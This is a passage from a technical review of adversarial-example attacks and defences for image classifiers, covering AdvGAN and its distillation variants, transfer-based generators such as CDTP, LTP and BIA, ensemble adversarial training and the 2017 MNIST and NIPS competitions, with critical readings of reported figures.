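An example with a single input value shows why the second update helps. Suppose the target's boundary between two classes is at 0.6, and no ordinary image lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A surrogate with its boundary at 0.5 classifies every ordinary image the same way as the target. The generator learns to move an image from 0.4 to 0.51, where the surrogate's classification changes and the adversarial loss drops to zero. The target still assigns the image to its original class. With static distillation, the attack ends in failure. With dynamic distillation, the attacker sends the image at 0.51 to the target, learns that the class has not changed and retrains the surrogate, whose boundary moves to perhaps 0.56. The generator now has to move the image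 further, and after a few rounds the image passes 0.6.

Papernot and colleagues also used the surrogate to choose new queries, but they explored the area around existing images in general. Dynamic distillation queries the target on the exact images the generator currently produces. Chistyakova and Pautov later used similar feedback for one image at a time.

The table shows Xiao and colleagues' results on undefended models, in percent. Models A, B and C are MNIST classifiers, and the other two networks classify CIFAR-10.

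| | A | B | C | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 |
| Success, semi-white-box | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Success, static distillation | 30.7 | 66.6 | 87.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Success, dynamic distillation | 93.4 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 78.5 | 81.8 |

Dynamic distillation made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, where static distillation hardly worked. On ResNet-32, the success rate rose from 10.3% to 78.5%. The semi-white-box attack still did better on all five models, by 4 to 7 percentage points on MNIST and 16 to 18 on CIFAR-10.

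### Does the black-box version depend on transfer?

Xiao and colleagues claim that AdvGAN can carry out black-box attacks "without depending on transferability", unlike Papernot and colleagues' method. This is hard to reconcile with how the attack works. In the black-box version, all of the generator's gradients come from the surrogate, and the attack succeeds only when an image made to fool the surrogate also fools the target, which is what transfer means.

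The static distillation results also suggest that the attack depends on transfer, because it did much better when the target shared the surrogate's architecture. On MNIST, the surrogate had the architecture of model C, and the attack succeeded on 87.3% of images against model C, 66.6% against model B and 30.7% against model A. With dynamic distillation, the success rates ranged only from 90.1% to 94.0%, which suggests that the extra queries made each surrogate more like its target in the ways that mattered for the attack.

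Other researchers classify this kind of attack differently. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query Efficient Black Box Attacks* (2021) treats training a surrogate on the target's outputs as a way to improve transfer, because it reduces the difference between the surrogate and the target. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), which also attacks through a distilled model, is presented as a study of transferability. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) accept AdvGAN as an alternative to transfer but note that both involve learning on a model other than the one under attack.

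Unlike many transfer attacks, AdvGAN does not have to rely on two independently trained networks happening to share the same weaknesses, because it can repeatedly check the surrogate against the target and correct it. One could measure how much the attack still relies on transfer by comparing the share of generated images that fool the surrogate with the share that fool the target, but Xiao and colleagues report only the success on the target.

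They also do not report the number of queries for static or dynamic distillation. The total could be large. If each surrogate update used one batch of 128 new adversarial images, 1,000 updates would require 128,000 queries. By comparison, Papernot and colleagues used 800 to 6,400 queries to attack Amazon's and Google's models. It is also unclear whether the target must return a probability for every class, as distillation usually assumes, or only a label.

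*DST* (2022), a later attack based on a trained surrogate, reports queries during training separately from queries during the attack itself. AdvGAN's only queries during the attack are the adversarial images themselves, so a count of queries per attacked image would leave out almost all the queries it needs. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query Efficient Black Box Attacks* states that an operator can easily defend against attacks that need so many queries for training. Dynamic distillation might be particularly easy to detect because it keeps sending new perturbations of the same images, but Xiao and colleagues did not test it against a monitored model.

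Xiao and colleagues assume the attacker has no prior knowledge of the training data, and they train the surrogate on separate images. They describe these images in one place as disjoint from the target's training data and in another as disjoint from AdvGAN's. In either case, the images come from the same benchmark as the target's training data, so the attacker has data with the right classes and distribution.

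### Defended models and an attacker who ignores the defence

In the tests most relevant to a defender, Xiao and colleagues applied three kinds of adversarial training to each of the five models. The first adds FGSM examples to the training data. The second, ensemble adversarial training, also adds FGSM examples computed on other networks. The third trains on PGD examples.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence and trained the generator on the undefended network. Xiao and colleagues call this a weaker threat model and argue that an attack which succeeds under it must be robust. The attacker had semi-white-box access only to the undefended network, so against the defended network this was a transfer attack from a surrogate with the same architecture.

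The table gives success rates in percent. "Optimisation" is the slow attack of the kind Carlini and Wagner developed, also computed on the undefended network.

| Model | Adversarial training with | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | FGSM | 4.3 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| MNIST A | Ensemble | 1.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| MNIST A | PGD | 4.4 | 2.96 | 5.6 |
| MNIST B | FGSM | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
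| MNIST B | Ensemble | 2.7 | 3.18 | 5.8 |
| MNIST B | PGD | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| MNIST C | FGSM | 2.7 | 2.95 | 18.7 |
| MNIST C | Ensemble | 1.6 | 2.2 | 13.5 |
| MNIST C | PGD | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | FGSM | 13.10 | 11.9 | 16.03 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Ensemble | 10.00 | 10.3 | 14.32 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | PGD | 22.8 | 21.4 | 29.47 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | FGSM | 5.04 | 7.61 | 14.26 |
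| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | Ensemble | 4.65 | 8.43 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | PGD | 14.9 | 13.90 | 20.75 |

AdvGAN had the highest rate in 14 of the 15 rows. The exception is model B with PGD training, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%, so Xiao and colleagues' statement that AdvGAN did better than both rivals on the defended models is not quite right.

The rates are low in absolute terms. The same generators succeeded on only 5.6% to 18.7% of MNIST images and 13.9% to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images against the defended models, compared with at least 94.7% of images against the undefended ones.

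Even these rates may overstate the attack's effect on CIFAR-10, because they seem to include images that the models would have misclassified anyway. Xiao and colleagues do not define which images they count or report the clean error of the defended models. However, FGSM's rate of 5.04% on the Wide ResNet trained with FGSM almost matches the undefended network's clean error of 5.0%. PGD training usually reduces clean accuracy more. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) lists a clean error of 12.9% for a public PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, and Xiao and colleagues based their Wide ResNet on the same design. If their PGD-trained version had a similar clean error, FGSM added about 2 percentage points, the optimisation attack 1 and AdvGAN 8. AdvGAN's effect would then be smaller than the table suggests, though larger relative to that of its rivals.

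The low rates in the table mostly show that perturbations trained on an undefended network transfer poorly to a defended one. These defences are less effective against white-box attacks. With white-box access, Mądry and colleagues had made a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassify 54% of images at the same limit. The result is still useful to an operator who suspects that somebody has copied a model and trained a generator on it. Adversarially retraining the model would make most of that generator's images fail, at least until the attacker obtains the new version.

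The black-box tests worked in the same way, except that the attacker trained the generator on a distilled surrogate. The targets were defended versions of model B on MNIST and of the ResNet on CIFAR-10. These are the success rates in percent:

| Data and attack | Target trained with FGSM | Target with ensemble training | Target trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AdvGAN | 11.5 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
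| MNIST, FGSM | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, optimisation | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AdvGAN | 15.96 | 12.47 | 24.28 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 13.58 | 10.49 | 22.96 |
| CIFAR-10, optimisation | 10.8 | 9.6 | 21.70 |

AdvGAN won every comparison, but the attacks had unequal access to the target. Xiao and colleagues computed the FGSM and optimisation examples on a different network, model A for MNIST and the Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, without querying the target. AdvGAN's surrogate, however, was trained on the undefended target's outputs. The table therefore doesn't separate the generator's effect from that of the queries. Running FGSM and the optimisation attack on AdvGAN's distilled surrogate would have been a fairer test.

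On MNIST, the black-box version also did better than the semi-white-box version on the same defended models. It reached 10.3% to 12.2% on model B, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for the generator trained on model B's own gradients. Those gradients came from the undefended network, so they could lead the generator to exploit weaknesses that the defended one did not share. The surrogate's architecture may also have mattered, since it was the same as model C's, and generators trained on model C produced the highest MNIST rates in the semi-white-box table. On CIFAR-10, the semi-white-box version did better, as expected given its greater access.

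Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN does well against defences because its images are closer to real ones. But they removed the discriminator only in the tests on undefended MNIST models, so the paper does not show whether a generator trained without one would have done worse on the defended models.

### The MNIST challenge and the meaning of 92.76%

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public contest. In June 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack an MNIST network trained with PGD. They published the architecture and training code but kept the weights and random seed secret. Entrants altered the 10,000 MNIST test images by at most 0.3 per pixel and emailed them to the organisers, who ran the network on them and ranked the entries by its accuracy, with the lowest accuracy first.

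AdvGAN came first with an entry dated 25 September 2017, in which the defended network still classified 92.76% of the altered images correctly. The abstract of the AdvGAN paper gives this figure as "92.76% accuracy" directly after a sentence about high attack success rates, so it is easy to mistake for a success rate. The network's error was 7.24%, or 724 of the 10,000 images, including the few it would have misclassified without an attack. *Adversarial Example Games* lists a clean error of 0.8% for the challenge's defended MNIST model, so the attack probably accounts for about 6.4 points.

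After the contest closed in October, the organisers released the secret weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. The table compares results from both stages. The 88.93% for AdvGAN comes from Xiao and colleagues, who tested it in the semi-white-box setting. That figure is not on the organisers' leaderboard.

| Attack | Attacker had the weights | Remaining accuracy (%) | Error (%) |
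|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | No | 92.76 | 7.24 |
| PGD on three PGD-trained copies | No | 93.54 | 6.46 |
| FGSM on a different network | No | 94.36 | 5.64 |
| FGSM on an undefended public copy | No | 96.08 | 3.92 |
| PGD with 50 random restarts | Yes | 89.62 | 10.38 |
| AdvGAN, semi-white-box | Yes, in training | 88.93 | 11.07 |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | Yes | 88.00 | 12.00 |

AdvGAN beat the runner-up, Florian Tramèr, by 78 images. Tramèr used ordinary PGD on three networks that he had trained with the same defence, so a standard method with well-chosen surrogates could achieve most of AdvGAN's result. Madry and colleagues used PGD on a single public, adversarially trained network and caused an error rate of only 2.21%.

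Xiao and colleagues do not say which network they trained the generator on for the contest. Dynamic distillation would have been awkward, because entrants could query the secret network only by emailing a file. The organisers did return the network's prediction for every image, so an entrant could in principle have learned from several submissions. The rules described the aim as finding "black-box (transfer) attacks", which would include training on the public code and submitting a single file.

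When trained with access to the defended network, the generator caused an error of 11.07%. This tests the defence harder than the earlier tables do, because the generator could adapt to the defended model. On the same model, Xiao and colleagues report errors of 8.31% for their optimisation attack and 6.34% for PGD. However, a stronger version of PGD on the organisers' leaderboard, with 50 random restarts, reached 10.38%, less than a percentage point below AdvGAN.

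The two sets of results may also come from different networks. FGSM is deterministic, so it should give the same accuracy each time on the same network, yet with the same loss Xiao and colleagues report 95.23% and the leaderboard lists 96.36%. Xiao and colleagues call their target the "public model", and the challenge had published a separate adversarially trained network alongside the secret one. Differences of a few tenths of a point between their figures and the leaderboard's therefore mean little.

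Later attacks found few further errors on the released network. A white-box attack from May 2018 reached 11.15%, and by August 2021 the best entry had reached 12.00%. The *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which only queries the network, came close with 11.75%, more than AdvGAN had achieved with gradients. It changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that brings the scores closer to a wrong answer. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's query attack, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, reached 8.53% with at most 5,000 queries per image, and its successful attacks needed 233 on average. AdvGAN's contest entry did not need a separate query search for each image, so the comparison shows what queries can add, but not which method is better for an attacker who cannot send them.

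The network's resistance depended heavily on the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit and found transferable examples that changed some pixels by more than 0.3 but still looked much like the originals. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the challenge network kept 92% accuracy against transfer attacks within the limit. Its accuracy fell to 56% when the attack turned at most 12 pixels black or white, while an undefended network kept 91% against the same attack.

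## Later generators aimed at models they never saw

AdvGAN's generator learned from the target's gradients or from a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. Later researchers wanted a generator that would also work on networks, and even kinds of image, that were not used in its training. Most kept a similar generator and changed its training loss.

### AI-GAN and AT-GAN

*AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) was one of two early successors that stayed closer to AdvGAN. Its generator takes the intended wrong class as an input, so one generator can aim at any class, whereas AdvGAN needs a new generator for each. Its discriminator also learns to classify altered images correctly, including images from a separate attack, and the generator has to fool both the discriminator and the target model.

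Bai and colleagues tested AI-GAN against the same three kinds of adversarial training as Xiao and colleagues. The attacker again trained on the undefended network without knowing about the defence. AI-GAN succeeded on 10.7% to 23.9% of MNIST images and 9.6% to 12.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with averages above 95% on undefended networks. It had the highest rate in 7 of 12 comparisons, but on CIFAR-10 it was never more than 2.5 percentage points ahead of PGD. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they counted images that were already in the chosen class. If they did, an attack that did nothing would score about 10%, since there are ten classes.

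In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and Hopcroft (2019) generate adversarial images without starting from an original image. They first train an ordinary GAN to produce images, such as handwritten digits, from random noise. They then copy its generator and adjust the copy until the target misclassifies its digits, while a second loss keeps each digit close to the one the first generator would have produced. Because there is no real image to compare against, the usual perturbation budget does not apply. The attack counts as a success only if a person would still read the digit as intended.

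AT-GAN's images fooled adversarially trained MNIST networks 90.0% to 99.9% of the time, but these rates are not comparable with AdvGAN's. The attacker apparently trained the generator on the defended network, which had learned to resist small changes to real digits, not newly generated ones. A transfer test is closer to the case of an attacker unaware of the defense. Images made for one MNIST network fooled defended versions of another 17.2% to 27.9% of the time, while PGD's images did so 4.1% to 6.5% of the time.

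### CDTP: training on paintings and cartoons

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them on ImageNet photographs. Other researchers call the attack CDTP or CDA. It has no discriminator that judges realism, and training works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a pretrained classifier as the surrogate and leaves its weights unchanged.
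2. The generator turns a painting into a new image, and the attacker clips every pixel value to within ε of the original.
3. The surrogate scores both the original and the altered painting.
4. The attacker computes a loss from the difference between the two sets of scores and adjusts the generator to raise it.

The paintings need no labels, because the attacker uses whatever class y the surrogate assigns to the original. If aₖ is the surrogate's score for class k on the original and a′ₖ its score on the altered painting, the relativistic loss is

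L = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

Ordinary cross-entropy uses a′ alone. Suppose the surrogate gives a painting scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three classes. Early in training, the altered painting gets almost the same scores, so the first class has a probability of about 0.997 and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the first score is about 0.003 in size. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the two sets of scores, which are all about 0. The formula turns these into about a third for each class, so the gradient is about 0.667 in size, roughly 200 times larger.

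Naseer and colleagues argue that larger gradients make the attack stronger. Gradient size is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Adam, the training algorithm they used, largely rescales gradients anyway. The relativistic loss also changes how much each image affects training. A painting that the surrogate classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to an early update under cross-entropy, but about as much as any other under the relativistic loss.

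The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. For a generator trained on paintings, replacing cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the rate by 7 to 9 percentage points on four other ImageNet networks.

The abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% at ε = 10/255, but these rates required a surrogate network trained on ImageNet. With one such surrogate, VGG-16, a generator trained on paintings fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 99.0% of photographs and the less similar ResNet-152 on 47.9%.

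In a stricter test, the surrogate was a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, so the attacker had neither ImageNet pictures nor an ImageNet model. Generators trained on paintings or comics had fooling rates of 29% to 48% on three ImageNet networks, and one trained on X-rays had rates of 21% to 41%. Random noise of the same size changed 17% to 24% of the predictions. The paper's conclusion reports 88% and 72% for this setting, but those figures come from tests at ε = 32/255, where noise alone reached 40% to 61%.

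### LTP and BIA: disrupting the middle layers

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the generator without using class scores at all. Their attack, LTP, compares what a middle layer ℓ of the surrogate computes for the original and altered images, and the generator learns to maximise the squared distance between them:

L = ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)‖²

They chose the middle layers, which pick up textures, because the filters there look similar in networks with different architectures, training data and even tasks. A perturbation that disrupts these layers in one network is therefore likely to disrupt them in another, and the later layers then receive corrupted input. Early layers detect edges and colours, and disrupting them takes large perturbations. The last layers respond to whole objects and depend heavily on the surrogate's own task.

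At ε = 10/255, LTP fooled undefended ImageNet networks other than the surrogate on an average of 86.8% of images, compared with 76.5% for CDTP. Training on comics instead of ImageNet raised LTP's average to 90.8%, so the attacker did not need the target's data. Training on X-rays worked less well. The generator itself also seems to matter, because PGD with the same loss averaged only 41.8%, although it ran for just ten steps and a longer attack might have narrowed the gap. A generator that must work on thousands of images cannot fit the details of any single one, which may help its perturbations transfer.

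*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reversed CDTP's direction. Its attacker has ImageNet pictures and networks but wants to fool classifiers for other tasks, such as telling bird species or car models apart, without querying them or knowing their data. The attack, BIA, also disrupts a middle layer, but it minimises the cosine similarity between the original and altered images' features, which depends only on the features' direction. If a layer outputs (3, 4) for the original and (6, 8) for the altered image, the distance between them is 5, which LTP would reward. The cosine similarity is still 1, so making the same features stronger does not help BIA.

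Zhang and colleagues add two techniques. The first, random normalisation, changes the brightness and contrast of images by random amounts before they reach the surrogate, which imitates datasets with different statistics. Pixel values in ImageNet, for instance, vary about twice as much as those in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The second averages all the feature maps in the chosen layer into a single map, which tends to be strongest where the object is, and uses it to give those positions more weight.

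Nine undefended networks that classify birds, cars and aircraft averaged 90.9% accuracy without an attack. CDTP lowered this to 61.9%, BIA to 29.2% and BIA with the weighted positions to 20.8%, all at ε = 10/255 with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. Undefended classifiers of house numbers were much harder to attack. The best version lowered their accuracy only from 96.0% to 81.5%, perhaps because digits share fewer textures with ImageNet's objects.

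In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) narrowed the loss further by training the generator to disrupt one specific neuron. They did this because they observed that attacks on a whole layer often concentrate on a few neurons that represent similar concepts and leave the others largely unaffected.

### Results on defended models

Naseer and colleagues also tested CDTP on three networks with ensemble adversarial training. At ε = 16/255, a generator trained on paintings against an undefended Inception-v3 succeeded on 65% to 75% of 1,000 images. Slightly blurring the generator's output before clipping it raised the success rate to between 76% and 85%. On a different set of 5,000 images, the same attack raised the error rate by 33 to 39 percentage points without the blur and by 43 to 48 with it.

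This attacker knew about the defence. More training made the generator better against undefended networks but worse against defended ones, so Naseer and colleagues stopped training early when the target was defended. Choosing the best stopping point requires a defended model to test on. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of network rely on different features. As training continues, the generator specialises in patterns that fool its undefended surrogate, which adversarial training has already made the target resistant to.

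The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers seven generation-based attacks at ε = 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate, and allows a comparison with newer methods. The table gives success rates in percent, including clean error. Inception-v3 and ViT, a vision transformer, are undefended. HGD is a denoiser, and NRP is a purification network.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | Diffusion purification |
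|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDTP | 95.9 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 94.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| LTP | 98.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| ADA | 75.9 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 1.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 79.8 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| DiffAttack | 47.1 | 30.7 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 59.2 | 34.3 |
| FAP | 46.4 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 66.9 | 21.4 |
| DSVA | 89.3 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |

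Progress in fooling ordinary networks has not carried over to adversarially trained ones. On Inception-v3, the best and worst attacks are more than 50 points apart. On the adversarially trained network, all seven attacks fall between 38.4% and 45.7%, and DiffAttack, one of the two weakest on Inception-v3, is the strongest. LTP beats CDTP on both undefended networks in the table but does slightly worse on four of the five defences.

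MI-FGSM, an ordinary iterative attack that takes ten FGSM steps and carries part of each gradient over to the next, reached 37.4% on Inception-v3 in the same benchmark, 61 points less than LTP. On the adversarially trained network it reached 40.6%, half a point less than LTP. Against diffusion purification, LTP still led by 26.0% to 13.3%.

HGD barely hindered CDTP or LTP, since what it left of their perturbations was enough to cause errors. ADA scored only 1.4% against the same defence, which is hard to explain because even a basic iterative attack that transfers poorly scored 5.9%.

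GE-AdvGAN and DSVA had the two highest rates against diffusion purification, but both did worse than LTP on Inception-v3. GE-AdvGAN trains its generator on gradients from several frequency-altered copies of each image, and DSVA attacks the features of two self-supervised transformers. DSVA's surrogates differ from the benchmark's default, so its rates reflect the choice of surrogate as well as the method.

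### Speed and training cost

How much time a trained generator saves depends on which attack it replaces. Wang, He and Hopcroft measured 0.2 seconds for AT-GAN to produce 1,000 MNIST images and 1.8 seconds for PGD, a difference that matters to few attackers. Generators look far more useful when compared with the slow optimisation attack in Xiao and colleagues' study.

Training a generator can easily take more computation than it later saves. BIA trains its generator on each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images once, and every image requires a gradient through the surrogate. A ten-step attack requires ten gradients per image, so 1.2 million gradients would be enough to attack 120,000 images directly. CDTP trains for ten rounds on 80,000 paintings, which takes as many gradients as attacking 80,000 images directly. These estimates ignore the computation needed to run the generator. Attackers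 may get by with less data, as Nakka and Salzmann found that fooling rates levelled off at around 5,000 training images.

Speed is a poor reason to train a generator for only a few thousand images. It is a better reason to use one when the attacker must alter images as they arrive, as in live video, or can obtain a generator that somebody else has trained. LTP and BIA also transfer better than many iterative attacks against undefended networks, which may be enough to justify the training. They have little of this advantage against adversarially trained networks.

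## Transfer attacks on the ImageNet defences of 2017 to 2019

Naseer and colleagues used CDTP to attack three networks with ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, designed these networks to resist adversarial examples made on other networks. By 2019, other researchers had developed transfer attacks against them, the best of which fooled them on about 80% of images.

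### Why single-step adversarial training failed

Training on PGD examples was too expensive for ImageNet in 2017, so researchers used examples that take only one gradient step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained an Inception v3 network this way. Their attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards y_LL, the class the network considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

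At ε = 16/256, Step-LL raised the error of an ordinary Inception v3 from 22.0% to 69.6%. The adversarially trained version had the same clean error, which Step-LL raised only to 26.6%. Multi-step attacks still defeated this network when the attacker had its parameters, but they rarely transferred. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore concluded that the network should also withstand black-box attackers.

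Tramèr and colleagues found that two defended networks misclassified transferred examples more often than white-box ones. They computed Step-LL examples on an undefended Inception v4, and the first defended network misclassified 36.3% of them, almost ten points more than when the attacker used that network's own gradients. The second, an Inception-ResNet v2 trained in the same way, misclassified 31.0% of the transferred examples and 21.4% of the white-box ones.

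When training replaces the search for the worst perturbation with a single gradient step, the network can reach a low loss in two ways. It can classify all nearby images correctly, or it can develop a sharply curved loss surface around each image, so that the gradient step leads to a harmless perturbation. The second is a form of gradient masking.

Several measurements point to the second solution. Step-LL reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradient was larger on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, whereas in defensive distillation the gradient vanishes. But it poorly predicted the loss further from the input. Examples computed on the trained network were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those computed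 on the ordinary Inception v3.

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for the random step and half for Step-LL, which raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was less useful for the first step than a random direction.

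### Training on other networks' examples

In ordinary adversarial training, the same parameters determine both the network's predictions and the adversarial examples it trains on, so training can lower the loss by making the examples weaker. Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the examples with other pre-trained, fixed networks, so that training could not weaken those examples. For each batch, they chose either the network being trained or one of the fixed networks and used it to turn half the images into Step-LL examples.

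They trained three networks with this method, two based on Inception v3 and one on Inception-ResNet v2, abbreviated here as v3-ens3, v3-ens4 and IncRes-ens. The 3 and 4 are the numbers of sources of adversarial examples, including the network itself. The table gives error rates in percent at ε = 16/256. The last column is the highest error from 20 transfer attacks, which used, separately and together, three networks that were not used in training.

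| Network | Adversarial training | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Own examples | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| v3-ens3 | Three sources | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| v3-ens4 | Four sources | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | None | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Own examples | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
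| IncRes-ens | Three sources | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The worst transfer attack raised the error of IncRes-ens by 6.8 points, compared with 14.7 for the same architecture trained only on adversarial examples generated from itself. Adding a fourth source network hardly helped against transfer attacks and made v3-ens4 much weaker against white-box Step-LL. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from generating the examples independently of the network being trained, and little from their variety.

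The new networks were no better than the old ones against white-box attacks with several steps or a random start. Their resistance to transfer attacks depended on the attacks available at the time. FGSM was the strongest transfer attack tested, because iterative attacks transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also covered only future attackers who were not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training.

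### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain's competition for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) ran from July to October 2017 and tested these defences against attacks by independent teams. According to Kurakin and colleagues, its three tracks had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round.

Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images with ImageNet classes. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew the budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and clipped any image that exceeded it. A program had 500 seconds per batch. Attackers could not query the defences.

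An untargeted attack scored a point each time a defence misclassified one of its images, and a targeted attack scored a point each time a defence assigned one of its images to the chosen class. A defence scored a point for each image it classified correctly, whichever attack produced it. The organisers scaled the totals so that a score of 1 meant success on every image.

IncRes-ens won the first development round with 95.3% accuracy, ahead of 69 other entries. After Tramèr and colleagues released it publicly, most of the final defences built on it, and attackers could compute gradients on it directly. IncRes-ens came 56th in the final round with 77.3%. The table shows some of the final results, in percent.

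| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level guided denoiser (HGD) | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas's series of image transformations | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | Median filter with adversarially trained networks | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 24 | Random changes to the image with IncRes-ens | 87.2 | 53.6 |
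| 56 | IncRes-ens alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The leading defences were less safe than the averages suggest, because the averages include many weak attacks and targeted attacks that seldom worked. A real attacker would choose the best attack available, and by that standard the 24th-place entry was much stronger than the winner.

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks of the competition. Its untargeted attack fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. Against the most resistant defence, its success rate was 13.6%. Its targeted attack scored 40.2%. The team had not seen targeted examples transfer to unknown models, so it aimed this attack at several commonly used networks. Every targeted attack in the competition scored zero against at least one defence.

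### HGD and random resizing

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the defence that won the NIPS 2017 competition. They first trained a denoiser to minimise the difference between each pixel of the cleaned image and the original. It removed more than half of the perturbation but did not improve the classifier's accuracy. On their hardest test set (ε = 16/255), it reduced the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the classifier's layers.

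HGD therefore compares what the classifier computes from the two images. If x̂ is the denoised image and f_ℓ the output of a late layer, the denoiser minimises

L = ‖f_ℓ(x̂) − f_ℓ(x)‖₁

This resembles the distance that LTP's generator maximises, except that HGD uses one of the classifier's last layers. Training updates only the denoiser, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. Liao and colleagues trained it on 210,000 adversarial images made with FGSM and its iterative version. They note that their "white-box" tests gave the attacker the classifier but not the denoiser, so the results are little evidence of how HGD would perform against an adaptive attacker.

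The runner-up needed no extra training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resize each image to a random size and pad it with a random border of zeros before classifying it. This weakens perturbations that rely on exact pixel positions. In the competition, the team resized images from 299 pixels on a side to between 310 and 330, padded them to 331, and averaged the predictions of IncRes-ens over 30 random versions of each image.

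*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a white-box attack that bypassed Xie and colleagues' defence by optimising the perturbation over the whole distribution of resizings and paddings. Only months earlier, Xie and colleagues had considered an attack over a larger set of random patterns computationally impossible. An attacker who could only use transfer still needed perturbations that would survive transformations in general.

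### Momentum

TsAIL's winning attack was MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It addresses the poor transfer of iterative attacks. Each step of an ordinary iterative attack follows the surrogate's latest gradient, so the attack can end up exploiting a peculiarity of that surrogate. MI-FGSM keeps a running sum g of past gradients and follows that instead:

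gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running sum of gradients starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step; μ = 1 worked best. Because gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, the attack divides each one by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running sum. Each of the T steps has size α = ε/T.

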